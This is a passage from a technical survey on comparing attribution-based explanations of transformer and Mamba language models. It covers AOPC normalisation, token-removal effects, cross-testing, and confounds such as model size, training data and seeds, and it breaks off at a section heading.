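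The lowest and highest attainable AOPC depend on the model. For example, suppose two models each have three inputs that start at 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. The AND model outputs 1 if both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1. The OR model outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. Both models ignore $x_3$.

| Model | Order of removal | Outputs after each removal | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | best: $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
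| AND | worst: $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0.667 |
| OR | best: $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0.667 |
| OR | worst: $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1, 1, 0 | 0.333 |

A perfect explanation of the OR model scores 0.667. The worst explanation of the AND model ranks the irrelevant input first and gets the same score. A language model behaves like the OR model when it can take a name from either of two mentions, and like the AND model when it needs two facts together.

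Attribution scores also depend on how many tokens a model relies on. Edin and colleagues compare two linear models with four inputs, one with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and one with weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The correct attributions are the weights themselves, yet their comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second.

To see whether real models differ in this way, Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal on Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. The highest attainable score was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT one. The two models also differ in training data, but Edin and colleagues recommend correcting for these limits even when models differ only in random seed.

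### Normalised AOPC

Their correction, normalised AOPC (NAOPC), places each score within the model's own range for that text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Perfect explanations of the AND and OR models now both score 1, and the worst both score 0.

Finding the limits takes the most computation. Twelve words have about 479 million possible orders, so exhaustive search is practical only for very short texts. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which keeps the $B$ most promising partial orders, extends each by every remaining token, keeps the best $B$ of the results, and repeats until no tokens remain. They run one search for the maximum and another for the minimum. Beam search can miss the true extremes but cannot overshoot them, so the range it finds may be too narrow, and by different amounts for different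 models.

They tested 12 transformers with eight attribution methods on five datasets, then checked how far normalisation reordered the models and how far it reordered the methods. In the table below, a rank correlation of 1 means that the order stayed the same:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
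| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually reordered the models more than the methods, though sufficiency on SNLI is an exception. Only three of the models were trained on AG-News, so the 0.25 for that dataset is less dramatic than it looks. Because the methods' order was mostly stable, rankings of several methods on one Mamba model probably don't need normalisation.

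Large gaps between models remained after normalisation. On Yelp, the best method, DecompX, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one BERT and 0.44 for one RoBERTa, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that this RoBERTa violates assumptions the methods share, such as that tokens contribute independently. A low NAOPC would then mean that the method fits the model poorly, not that the model is hard to explain.

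NAOPC gives models the same minimum and maximum scores, but not the same average score for a random order. In the AND model, four of the six possible orders reach the maximum, so a random order has an average NAOPC of 0.667. In the OR model only two do, so the average is 0.333. A score of 0.5 is therefore worse than chance for the AND model but better than chance for the OR model. Reporting scores relative to a random order shows this difference. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) reports scores this way for transformers that process brain recordings.

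The measure that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used to test MambaLRP equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. A random order scores near zero, and perfect explanations of the AND and OR models both score 0.333. But the correct attributions for the two linear models score 0.25 and 0.55, so this measure's scores can't safely be compared across models either.

NAOPC requires too much computation to be practical for long texts. Its beam search runs the model about $BN^2$ times. With $B = 5$, which was enough for most of the datasets, a 110-million-parameter BERT took about a minute for 100 tokens on one A100 processor and about ten minutes for 512. AG-News needed $B = 1{,}000$. Even at $B = 5$, a text of 32,000 tokens would need about five billion runs, so anyone studying distant context has to remove larger units. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents,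 removes features in chunks of equal percentage, so every input takes the same number of steps. With 20 chunks, the search would take about 2,000 runs, but it would only evaluate the ranking of 1,600-token chunks.

### What removing a token does to each architecture

All of these scores assume that removing a token removes only its information. But a text with gaps may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. This would bias the comparison against whichever architecture handles gaps worse.

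Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found a large bias of this kind in image classifiers. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size, by blacking out patches of the image for ResNet and dropping the corresponding tokens for ViT. ResNet soon changed its predictions even when they removed the least relevant patches first, and its predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble a pattern of black squares. ViT kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing.

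Jain and colleagues then ran a perturbation test on explanations from LIME, an attribution method that switches regions of the input on and off and fits a score to each region's effect. On ResNet, the model's own explanations did no better than explanations made for ViT, or even random ones. On ViT, its own explanations did best, followed by those of a second ViT trained from a different seed. When they retrained ResNet with half of the patches missing, its own explanations did best there too. The original ResNet's poor result therefore reflects the effect of removing patches more than which parts of the image ResNet relies on.

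A transformer can leave a token out fairly cleanly, by blocking attention to it in every layer. In Mamba, it is less clear what leaving a token out should mean. *Dynamic Vision Mamba* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that setting a token to zero and deleting it give different outputs, because a zeroed token still advances the state by one step and makes earlier information decay. The paper also describes an earlier method, HiddenAlign, which stops a token from writing to the state but still lets it make the state decay.

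The choice can determine whether a token's attribution score is positive or negative. In the earlier four-token Mamba example, where the output was 2.242, token 3 both added to the output and erased most of what tokens 1 and 2 had written.

| Treatment of token 3 | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| It writes nothing but still erases | 1.342 | −0.900 |
| A blank token with a decay factor of 0.9 replaces it | 2.539 | +0.297 |
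| The experimenter deletes it and closes the gap | 2.710 | +0.468 |

If token 3 still erases, the output falls, and a perturbation test counts the token as support. Blanking or deleting the token makes the output rise, so the same test counts it as opposition. Deletion is the closest equivalent to blocking attention in a transformer, because it removes both the token's content and its effect on other tokens. The match isn't exact, because deletion also changes which tokens fall within the short convolution's window.

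Results on trained models suggest that how tokens are dropped greatly affects accuracy. In *Rethinking Token Reduction for State Space Models*, Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied a pruning method designed for transformers to a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, dropping less important tokens inside its layers. When this cut computation by 20%, average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 63.8% to 49.6%. With their own method, which prunes some tokens and merges others, accuracy fell to 58.7% for the same reduction in computation. These results cover only Mamba-2, so they don't show whether a transformer would have lost less accuracy.

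Replacement tokens can themselves change a model's output. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-sequence token instead, and they suspect that it changed the output even where it replaced unimportant words. A recurrent model's output might change even more if the model has learned to clear its state at the end of a document.

### Scores that are not on one scale

Attribution methods also differ in what their scores add up to. As *MambaLIFT* (2026) points out for a vision Mamba, MambaLRP divides up the class score, while integrated gradients divides up the difference between that score and the score on a reference input, such as a blurred image. If the image scores 6 and the reference scores 5, the attributions sum to 6 under MambaLRP and to 1 under integrated gradients. Gradient times input has no fixed total.

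Comparisons also depend on how negative scores are handled. Suppose two distant tokens have scores of +3 and −2 and a nearby token has +1. The distant tokens account for 50% of the signed total, 83% of the total in absolute values, and 75% if the method drops negative scores. A study that used signed scores for one architecture and absolute scores for another could report a difference in the use of distant context where none exists. The LRP rules for different architectures divide relevance differently at gates and in attention, which can have the same effect.

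Lists of the top few tokens avoid the problem of totals, but they hide how concentrated the relevance is. Edin and colleagues suggest measuring concentration separately, with entropy. For their two linear models, the entropies correspond to relevance spread evenly over about 3.6 and 2.2 inputs. This difference between the models is real, and measuring it directly keeps it from being mistaken for a difference in faithfulness.

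The output also needs a fixed scale. If removing a word lowers a probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the drop is only 0.009 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds, so a more confident model can look less sensitive because its probabilities are close to 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares the attribution method S1-SHAP with the widely used KernelSHAP, computed on probabilities. S1-SHAP was significantly better when the test measured evidence in log-odds (adjusted p = 0.004), but the two methods did not differ significantly in AOPC on probabilities (p = 0.606).

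The same name can also refer to different measures. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) uses "AOPC" for the drop after masking a single fixed percentage of tokens, with no average over steps. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third criterion, infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For the OR model, an explanation that names only $x_1$ is sufficient, because keeping $x_1$ alone preserves the output, but it isn't comprehensive, because removing $x_1$ changes nothing. For the AND model, the same explanation is comprehensive but not sufficient. If one architecture stores facts more redundantly than another, the choice of criterion could therefore determine which one appears to have the better explanations.

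### Running one method on every model

One remedy is to use a method that treats every model as a black box. *What made you do this?* (2018) uses such a method to compare an LSTM and a convolutional network, both trained to predict reviewers' opinions of aroma. The method finds small sets of words that are enough for a confident prediction, then clusters these sets to identify the concepts each network relies on. *Less is More* (2025) applies a single black-box method to a convolutional network, a vision transformer and two vision models built on Mamba.

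This removes the differences between LRP rules, but not the other obstacles. Black-box methods remove parts of the input, so their results depend on how each model reacts to the gaps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet with eight colours for the missing patches, and the top-ranked regions agreed little more than random selections would. The limits on AOPC also remain. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses LIME and KernelSHAP to study how pruning attention layers affects faithfulness, which it measures with AOPC-based comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Pruning could change how many tokens the model relies on, and therefore the attainable scores, even if the explanations stayed equally good.

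Comparing ranks or positions is safer than comparing totals. For example, a researcher can count how many of each model's ten highest-ranked tokens lie more than 1,000 tokens back. That count depends only on the order of tokens within each model, though the order still has to be right for both.

Tasks with a known answer can be used to check how attribution scores rank tokens without removing any, but different measures of that ranking can still favor different architectures. On the copying task of Pitorro and Treviso, implicit attention had a slightly higher area under the curve for the original Mamba than for Mamba-2. But its average precision was 0.36 for the original and 0.49 for Mamba-2, and the share of true source tokens among its top-ranked ones was 0.22 and 0.39. The area under the curve covers the whole ranking, while the other two measures depend mostly on the top, which matters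 more for claims about which tokens a model relied on most.

### Cross-testing

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) introduced cross-testing, which compares what models use without comparing their attribution scores. The experimenter uses an explanation of one model to find the important parts of an image, then shows those parts to a second model. If the second model recognises the object, the evidence that mattered to the first is enough for the second too.

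Jiang and colleagues applied this to 5,000 ImageNet images and a range of convolutional networks and transformers, most of them with 19 to 28 million parameters. An attribution method called iGOS++ ranked the regions of each image. They started from a blurred image, revealed the regions in that order, and recorded the average confidence along the way. Since some models are more confident than others, they rescaled each model's score so that 0 is its confidence on a fully blurred image and 1 its confidence on the original. Four of the models gave these results:

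| Evidence chosen for | Shown to VGG19 | Shown to ResNet-50 | Shown to ConvNeXt-T | Shown to Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (convolutional) | 0.944 | 0.880 | 0.823 | 0.824 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.863 | 0.926 | 0.821 | 0.818 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, transformer-like design) | 0.651 | 0.719 | 0.947 | 0.749 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.796 | 0.943 |

Every model does best on its own evidence. ConvNeXt-T also recognises objects fairly well from VGG19's evidence (0.823), but VGG19 does much worse on ConvNeXt-T's (0.651). Jiang and colleagues conclude that the older convolutional networks rely on fewer features, probably a subset of those that newer networks use. VGG19's high score on its own evidence makes it less likely that it does worse on ConvNeXt-T's simply because partly blurred images confuse it.

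The results still depend on the attribution method. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with Score-CAM, most of the groupings stayed the same, but ConvNeXt-T scored higher on the evidence chosen for VGG19 (0.752) than on its own (0.632). A model should not do better on evidence chosen for another model, so Score-CAM probably describes ConvNeXt-T poorly. Cross-testing reveals this problem, which would not be visible in a table of raw attributions.

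### Sub-explanation counting

Their other method measures how a model combines its evidence. They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient explanations, the smallest sets of patches that give the model at least 90% of its confidence on the full image. Then they removed patches from these sets one by one and counted how many of the smaller sets, or sub-explanations, still gave at least 50% of that confidence.

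| Model | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, taught by a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

A high count means that confidence falls gradually as patches are removed, which Jiang and colleagues call compositional behaviour. Networks with a low count lose confidence quickly as patches are removed from any one set. Many of these networks have several small sets, any one of which can support the prediction, and this behaviour is termed disjunctive. These properties also shift the limits of AOPC, but here the aim is to measure them.

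It would be natural to credit attention for the gap between ResNet-50 and Swin-T, but ConvNeXt-T has no attention and its count is also in the thousands. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained variants of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. Shrinking the area that each layer can see cut the counts by about 40%. They then changed the normalisation layer, which rescales activations inside the network:

| Variant | Layer normalisation | Group normalisation | Batch normalisation |
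|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, smaller filters | 3,090 | 7,477 | 673 |
| Swin-T, smaller attention windows | 4,276 | 7,039 | 943 |

Switching from layer to batch normalisation cut the count by 78% in both networks and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately, lets a few large activations dominate the prediction. Language models rarely use batch normalisation, so these numbers don't apply to them. But Mamba-2, unlike the original Mamba, has a normalisation step after its gate. A difference between either version and a transformer could likewise come from a part unrelated to recurrence or attention.

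The difference in counts was much larger than the variation between training runs. Over three seeds, Swin-T averaged 6,349 sub-explanations with a standard deviation of 488, while a ResNet-50 averaged 214 with a standard deviation of 68. The method of removing patches mattered more than the seed. When patches were greyed out instead of blurred, Swin-T's count fell from 7,268 to 1,374, and ResNet-50's fell only from 297 to 234. Swin-T had about 24 times as many sub-explanations as ResNet-50 with blurring and about six times as many with grey, so the direction of the difference is credible, but its size depends too much on the removal method to be trusted.

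### What a fair comparison needs

To compare attribution scores fairly between a transformer and a Mamba model, an experimenter would first plant evidence in texts and confirm that the attribution method finds it in both models. The experimenter would then compute scores for the same output in both models, preferably the log-odds of one answer against another, and use the same units of text. If the tokenisers differ, whole words or sentences are the natural units.

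A test that removes text should use at least two kinds of removal, including one that deletes both a token's content and its effect on the recurrent state. It should report the result for a random order and, when the text is short enough, the highest and lowest attainable scores. Fine-tuning both models on texts with random gaps would make them react less to the gaps themselves, as retraining did for ResNet, but the results would describe the fine-tuned models.

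Cross-testing, in which one model is given the evidence identified for another, is the best way to check claims about which evidence the models use. It should include a second model of each architecture, trained from a different seed. If a transformer's evidence works as well for Mamba as for the second transformer, there is no sign that the two architectures need different evidence, however different their attribution maps look.

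## Model size, training data and other confounds

Most comparisons of explanations use public checkpoints, the saved weights of trained models. Checkpoints with different architectures nearly always differ in other ways too, and any of these differences could change the explanations, even if the explanation method is flawless. For example, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the tokens that Mamba-130M and Llama-3 relied on when continuing long texts. Llama-3 is a transformer with 8 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as Mamba-130M, and its training was different. The researchers therefore leave open how far their findings depend on training data and model complexity.

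### What else differs between two checkpoints

Matching models by total *parameter count* can be misleading. A language model has an input table with one vector per token in its vocabulary, and an output table that turns its final vector into a score for each possible next token. Mamba uses the same table for both (tied embeddings), whereas the Pythia transformers use two separate tables. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, one table holds about 39 million parameters, which is more than the difference between Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M. Without the tables, Mamba-130M is slightly larger than Pythia-160M.

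Tied embeddings also affect some explanation tools. The logit lens applies the output table to a middle layer's activations to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In Mamba's earliest layers, the activations are still close to the current token's input vector, so a table shared between input and output mostly returns the current token. Paulo and colleagues found that the lens predicted the next token much worse in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV-v4's, but that the two models were similar in later layers. Both models are recurrent, so recurrence can't explain the early gap, and they attribute it to the tied tables.

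*Depth* affects every layer-by-layer comparison. Mamba-130M has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12, because a Mamba layer has about half the parameters of a transformer layer, which combines attention with a feed-forward network. Layer 6 is therefore a quarter of the way through Mamba and halfway through Pythia. Plotting results against the fraction of depth, as Paulo and colleagues do, lines up the ends of the curves. But disabling one layer removes about 4% of Mamba's layers and 8% of Pythia's, so Mamba could appear to spread a task over more of the network only because its layers are smaller.

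The number of *training tokens* can determine whether two architectures differ much in score. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared 8-billion-parameter models on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions. After 1.1 trillion training tokens, Mamba-2 scored 17 points below the transformer when the prompt included five worked examples. In a separate pair trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap was 1.37 points. From the shorter runs alone, the gap could be mistaken for a permanent limit of recurrence. The longer runs also used larger batches and a higher learning rate, so the extra tokens may not account for all of the narrowing. More training did not, however, remove Mamba-2's disadvantage at looking up numbers in a phone book.

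The scoring method also mattered. When Waleffe and colleagues removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities of the answer texts, Mamba-2 scored 38.2% and the transformer scored 39.2%, with both trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They conclude that the two models had the same knowledge, but Mamba-2 needed more training to handle the multiple-choice format. Anyone explaining why each model chose the letter B would have been comparing a model that could handle the format with one that mostly couldn't.

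The *training corpus* influences which words a model associates with one another, and so which tokens and features appear in an explanation. *Trained context length* matters most for claims about distant context. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gave Llama-2 texts longer than the 4,096-token maximum used in its training, and it produced repetitive nonsense. Its attributions were spread more evenly across the context than Mamba's, but they fell mostly on line breaks and start-of-text markers. A researcher who looked only at the positions of these tokens might have concluded that Llama-2 made better use of distant information.

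Distances measured in tokens depend on the *tokeniser*, which splits text into tokens. A tokeniser with a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer tokens, so "1,000 tokens back" can mean a different place in the same text for each model. Splitting also affects lists of top-ranked tokens. If one model's tokeniser cuts "orthodontist" into three pieces that score 2 each, the word can take up three of the top five places. Merging the pieces means choosing whether to add their scores, which gives 6, or take the maximum, which gives 2.

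*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) deals with this problem for two Mamba-2 models, with vocabularies of 256,000 and 32,768 tokens, by using phone-book entries. Both tokenisers split the text after the name almost identically, into a separator, ten single digits and a line break, so the digits line up between models, although the names may not.

*Fine-tuning*, or further training for a particular use, can change the behaviour under study. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B and the transformer BTLM-3B on the same chat data before comparing the effects of steering vectors. For a larger pair, they fine-tuned the recurrent RWKV-v5 on that data but used Meta's chat version of Llama-2. If steering changes the two larger models' refusal rates by different amounts, the cause could be Meta's chat training.

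Finally, the *settings of the explanation tool* can favour one model. Paulo and colleagues found that steering vectors of equal length had unequal effects, because the models' activations differ in size. They also report each model's strongest effect across all layers, which gives a deeper model more chances to produce a high number. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested eight combinations of LRP rules on a single vision Mamba and got faithfulness scores from 4.196 to 4.715. A difference of that size between two models could come entirely from tuning the method on only one of them.

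### Gendered words in the explanations for "nurse"

One published comparison combines several of these confounds. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, fine-tuned transformers to tell which of five medical occupations a short biography describes. For each biography, they took the five words with the highest attribution scores and counted how many were gendered. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed this procedure for Mamba, using MambaLRP, and set their results beside the earlier ones:

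| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Gendered share, "nurse" | Gendered share, "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 124 million | 86.9% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| T5-base | 223 million | 89.7% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 88.0% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Mamba-130M | 130 million | 89.1% | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 90.3% | 0.042 | 0.001 |

A share of 0.24 means that about 1.2 of the top five words are gendered. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that both Mamba models depend less on gendered words than the three transformers, and suggest that this bias falls as models get larger.

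There is little evidence here of a difference between architectures. For "nurse", the transformers differ from one another by up to 0.18, while RoBERTa and Mamba-130M differ by only 0.002. Even that gap may be due to rounding, because RoBERTa's figure is given to two decimal places and the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.055 to 0.065, above or below Mamba-130M's 0.058. The same is true of the two models' figures for "surgeon". The two Mamba models differ by 0.016.

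GPT-2 is arguably the proper comparison for Mamba, because both read from left to right, while RoBERTa sees the whole text at once. The gap between GPT-2 and Mamba-130M is large, about 0.18, which could support the architectural reading, but the two models also differ in pretraining data and fine-tuning. Eberle and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and trained for up to 30 epochs, or passes through the data, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used one learning rate and at most 10 epochs.

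The attribution rules also differ, and GPT-2's excess was largest under LRP. One possible reason is that many biographies open with "She" or "He", and transformers like GPT-2 often attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. Putting a neutral word at the start of every biography would test this. A more direct test of bias would be to swap "she" for "he" in each text and measure how much each model's prediction changes, which requires no attribution method.

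### A feature count that its authors withdrew

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained a small Mamba and a small transformer on about 21 years of stock-market data. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features that respond to rising, falling or sideways markets. In an earlier version of the paper, they counted 283 such features in Mamba and 170 in the transformer, and treated this as an advantage for Mamba. They have since withdrawn the comparison because the two SAEs had inputs of very different dimensions.

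In the new comparison, both SAEs take activations of 256 numbers and have 1,024 features, of which 32 can be active at a time. Mamba has 115 selective features and the transformer has 20. Mamba's count was 1.7 times the transformer's before the correction and almost six times after it, so controlling for a confound does not always shrink a difference. The SAEs may not explain all of the change, because Roy and colleagues had also removed an extra training task that taught the models to predict the market labels, and three inputs that helped define those labels.

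Roy and colleagues call the matched counts "descriptive only" and say the counts do not show that Mamba is superior. They interpret the counts as a difference in how widely each model spreads information related to market conditions. Neither model represents those conditions well enough for a classifier to identify them. On labels that did not overlap with the inputs, classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.343 for Mamba, 0.313 for the transformer and 0.315 for random features, where 1 is a perfect score.

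I would be cautious even about the descriptive difference, because the models are not matched. Mamba has six layers and the transformer has four. Roy and colleagues describe the parameter counts as equivalent, but the transformer's stated dimensions imply about 3.2 million parameters in its layers, compared with 5.7 million for the whole Mamba model. They also divide each model's count of selective features by the full dictionary of 1,024 features, so the resulting fractions don't account for how many features ever become active. If the transformer's SAE had fewer active features, it would probably have fewer selective ones too.

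In another of their controls, an SAE trained on a randomly initialised Mamba recovered the original market labels almost as well as one trained on the real model (0.364 against 0.398). Applying the same control here, by counting selective features in untrained versions of both architectures, would show how much of the gap between 115 and 20 exists before any learning.

### Five designs, ranked by what they control

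The available comparisons range from pairs that share almost nothing to layers from the same training run:

| Design | What is held constant | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched checkpoints | the test, at most | everything above |
| Pairs trained on one corpus | corpus, approximate size | tokens seen, context length, depth, embeddings |
| Waleffe and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models | data, tokeniser, context length, approximate size, most training settings | depth, position encoding, some smaller components |
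| Small models trained from scratch | the same, plus data order and several seeds if the experimenter chooses | depth; whether the result holds at larger scale |
| Layers within one hybrid | the whole training run | the job each layer learns alongside the others |

Checkpoints that aren't matched for size and training data can still show that an architecture is capable of something. If Mamba-130M uses a token from thousands of positions back, then a state-space model can do so, whatever Llama-3 does. But comparing these two models can't show that architecture causes a difference between them.

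Paulo and colleagues compare models trained on the same corpus. For the tuned lens, they use models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text used to train both the original Mamba and Pythia. For steering, they compare the transformer BTLM-3B with a version of Mamba-2.8B, both trained on SlimPajama. Two models trained on the same corpus may still have seen different amounts of it, or pieces of different lengths. The "8k" in BTLM's full name, BTLM-3B-8k, refers to a context of about 8,000 tokens, so a study of distant context would have to check that Mamba's training included texts that long.

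Waleffe and colleagues removed most of these differences by training all the models themselves:

| | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 8.53 | 8.15 | 8.24 | 8.66 |
| Layers | 32 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Position encoding | rotary | none | none | none |
| Main normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm |
| Activation function | SwiGLU | GELU | GELU | GELU |
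| Training tokens (trillions) | 1.1 and 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 and 3.5 | 1.1 and 3.5 |

All the models were trained on the same mixture of 70% English, 15% other languages and 15% code, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. They shared a tokeniser with 256,000 entries and had untied embeddings. Models with the same data budget also shared a batch size and learning-rate schedule. Identical settings could still favour one architecture, but smaller trials suggested that Mamba and the transformer work well with similar settings. The hybrid's layers are counted differently from the transformer's. It has 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers.

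The comparison is still between complete designs. A difference between the transformer and Mamba-2 could come from attention, the normalisation, the activation function or rotary position encoding, which lets attention take account of how far apart two tokens are. Such details can matter, as Jiang and colleagues showed for normalisation in vision models. Training runs at this scale are also expensive, so there are no repeat runs to show how much the results vary with the seed.

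Experiments on small models take little compute to repeat, and an experimenter can add or remove one component at a time. The results may not hold for larger models, which can divide a task among more layers and are trained on more varied text.

Comparing the attention and recurrent layers within one hybrid model gives the strictest controls, since the layers share the data, tokeniser, training and seed. But it shows how the layers divide the work in that model, which can differ from what each type would learn alone. If the attention layers learn to retrieve distant names, training puts little pressure on the recurrent layers to do the same. Disabling the attention layers might then destroy the model's recall, even though a pure Mamba of the same size would have learned to recall some names through its state.

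### Whether to match parameters, compute, loss or accuracy

Comparisons usually match models by parameter count, which suits the question of what each architecture does with a given amount of storage for what it learns. Models with equal parameter counts can still need different amounts of compute. Attention's compute grows with the square of the text's length, while a recurrence's grows in proportion to the length, so two models that use equal compute at 2,000 tokens will use unequal compute at 32,000. Training time also depends on software and hardware. Waleffe and colleagues' Mamba took almost three times as long to train as their Mamba-2, so they did not train it on the larger dataset.

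Matching the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, makes the models equally good at their training task. This helps to separate the effects of architecture from those of one model being less well trained. But one model may need more training data to reach the same loss, so the amount of data then differs. Models with similar average scores can also differ in particular skills. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Waleffe and colleagues' transformer and Mamba-2 averaged 67.9% and 68.6% on five standard tests, but their MMLU scores differed by 17 points.

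Two models can be compared on how they produce a behaviour only if both can produce it, because a model that guesses has no successful mechanism to find. But choosing checkpoints with equal accuracy can remove the effect under study, for example if recurrence itself makes recall harder to learn. Restricting the analysis to questions that both models answer correctly has a similar drawback, since these may be the easy ones.

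Which variables to hold equal depends on the question. For a claim about mechanisms, I would train the models with equal parameter counts on the same data, then repeat the analysis at checkpoints with equal loss and on examples that both models answer correctly. If the models differ only when one is behind in training, the result is better described as a difference in learning speed.

### Seeds and sizes as yardsticks

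Two models with the same architecture and training data still differ if their random initialisation and data order differ. The size of this difference is the seed baseline. Suppose a transformer scores 0.50 on some measure and a Mamba model scores 0.42. If transformers trained from other seeds score between 0.40 and 0.52, the Mamba score is within the transformer range. Comparing only one model of each kind would not reveal this. Testing on more examples would make each model's score more precise, but would not show how much scores vary between training runs.

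An architectural effect should also be larger than the effect of size within one family. Models with different architectures cannot match in parameters, depth and compute all at once, so any pair differs somewhat in size. If a measure changes more between Mamba sizes than between Mamba and a transformer, the size mismatch could explain the result. The gendered-word comparison fails this test for RoBERTa and Mamba-130M.

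A simple correction for size may not work, because the effect of size can change direction between datasets. For example, MambaLRP's faithfulness score was higher for the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba than for the 1.4-billion-parameter one on medical biographies, but lower on film reviews. It is safer to test several sizes of each architecture on the same task and compare the curves of score against size. This matters most when the models differ greatly in size, since a tenfold difference in parameters may change a measure far more than a difference of a few per cent.

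### Training phases across architectures

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) introduces the Parc suite, which has six seeds each of a Pythia transformer (160 million parameters), Mamba (130 million) and RWKV-4 (169 million). All three architectures use the same tokeniser and, for a given seed, train on the same sequences at the same steps. Each model trained for 4,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens of web text, with 73 checkpoints saved. Researchers comparing the architectures can therefore measure a seed baseline for each, or pick checkpoints with equal loss.

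Michaelov and colleagues asked whether these models, and existing Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to 12 billion parameters, learn to predict words in the same order. They recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to tens of thousands of words in natural sentences. They then tried to predict those probabilities from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words in the training corpus (its 5-gram probability), and how similar it is in meaning to the words before it.

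Every architecture went through the same phases. Early in training, the models' predictions came to follow word frequency, and the influence of similarity of meaning also grew. Then the influence of frequency fell while that of 5-gram probability rose. Finally, the influences began to stabilise. These three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities at the peak of the frequency phase, depending on the model, and at least half of it later in training.

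The phases varied more in timing than in order. Models trained on web text generally entered the phases after fewer steps than the public Pythia models, despite processing only a quarter as many tokens per step. The phases were more pronounced in larger models, where the influence of word frequency fell further and that of 5-gram probability rose further. Different seeds gave almost identical curves. Within the Parc suite, the models' log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher between seeds and between architectures at every recorded step from step 80 onwards.

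This is good evidence that small transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models make similar predictions on ordinary sentences and learn to do so in a similar order. It is much weaker evidence about their mechanisms, because attention and recurrence can both produce probabilities that follow word frequency. Each model also receives only the earlier words of a single sentence, so the test could not detect differences in how the models use distant context. Michaelov and colleagues note that their Mamba and RWKV models are small and briefly trained, and that larger ones might develop differently.

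## What recall tests and attributions show about long-range context use

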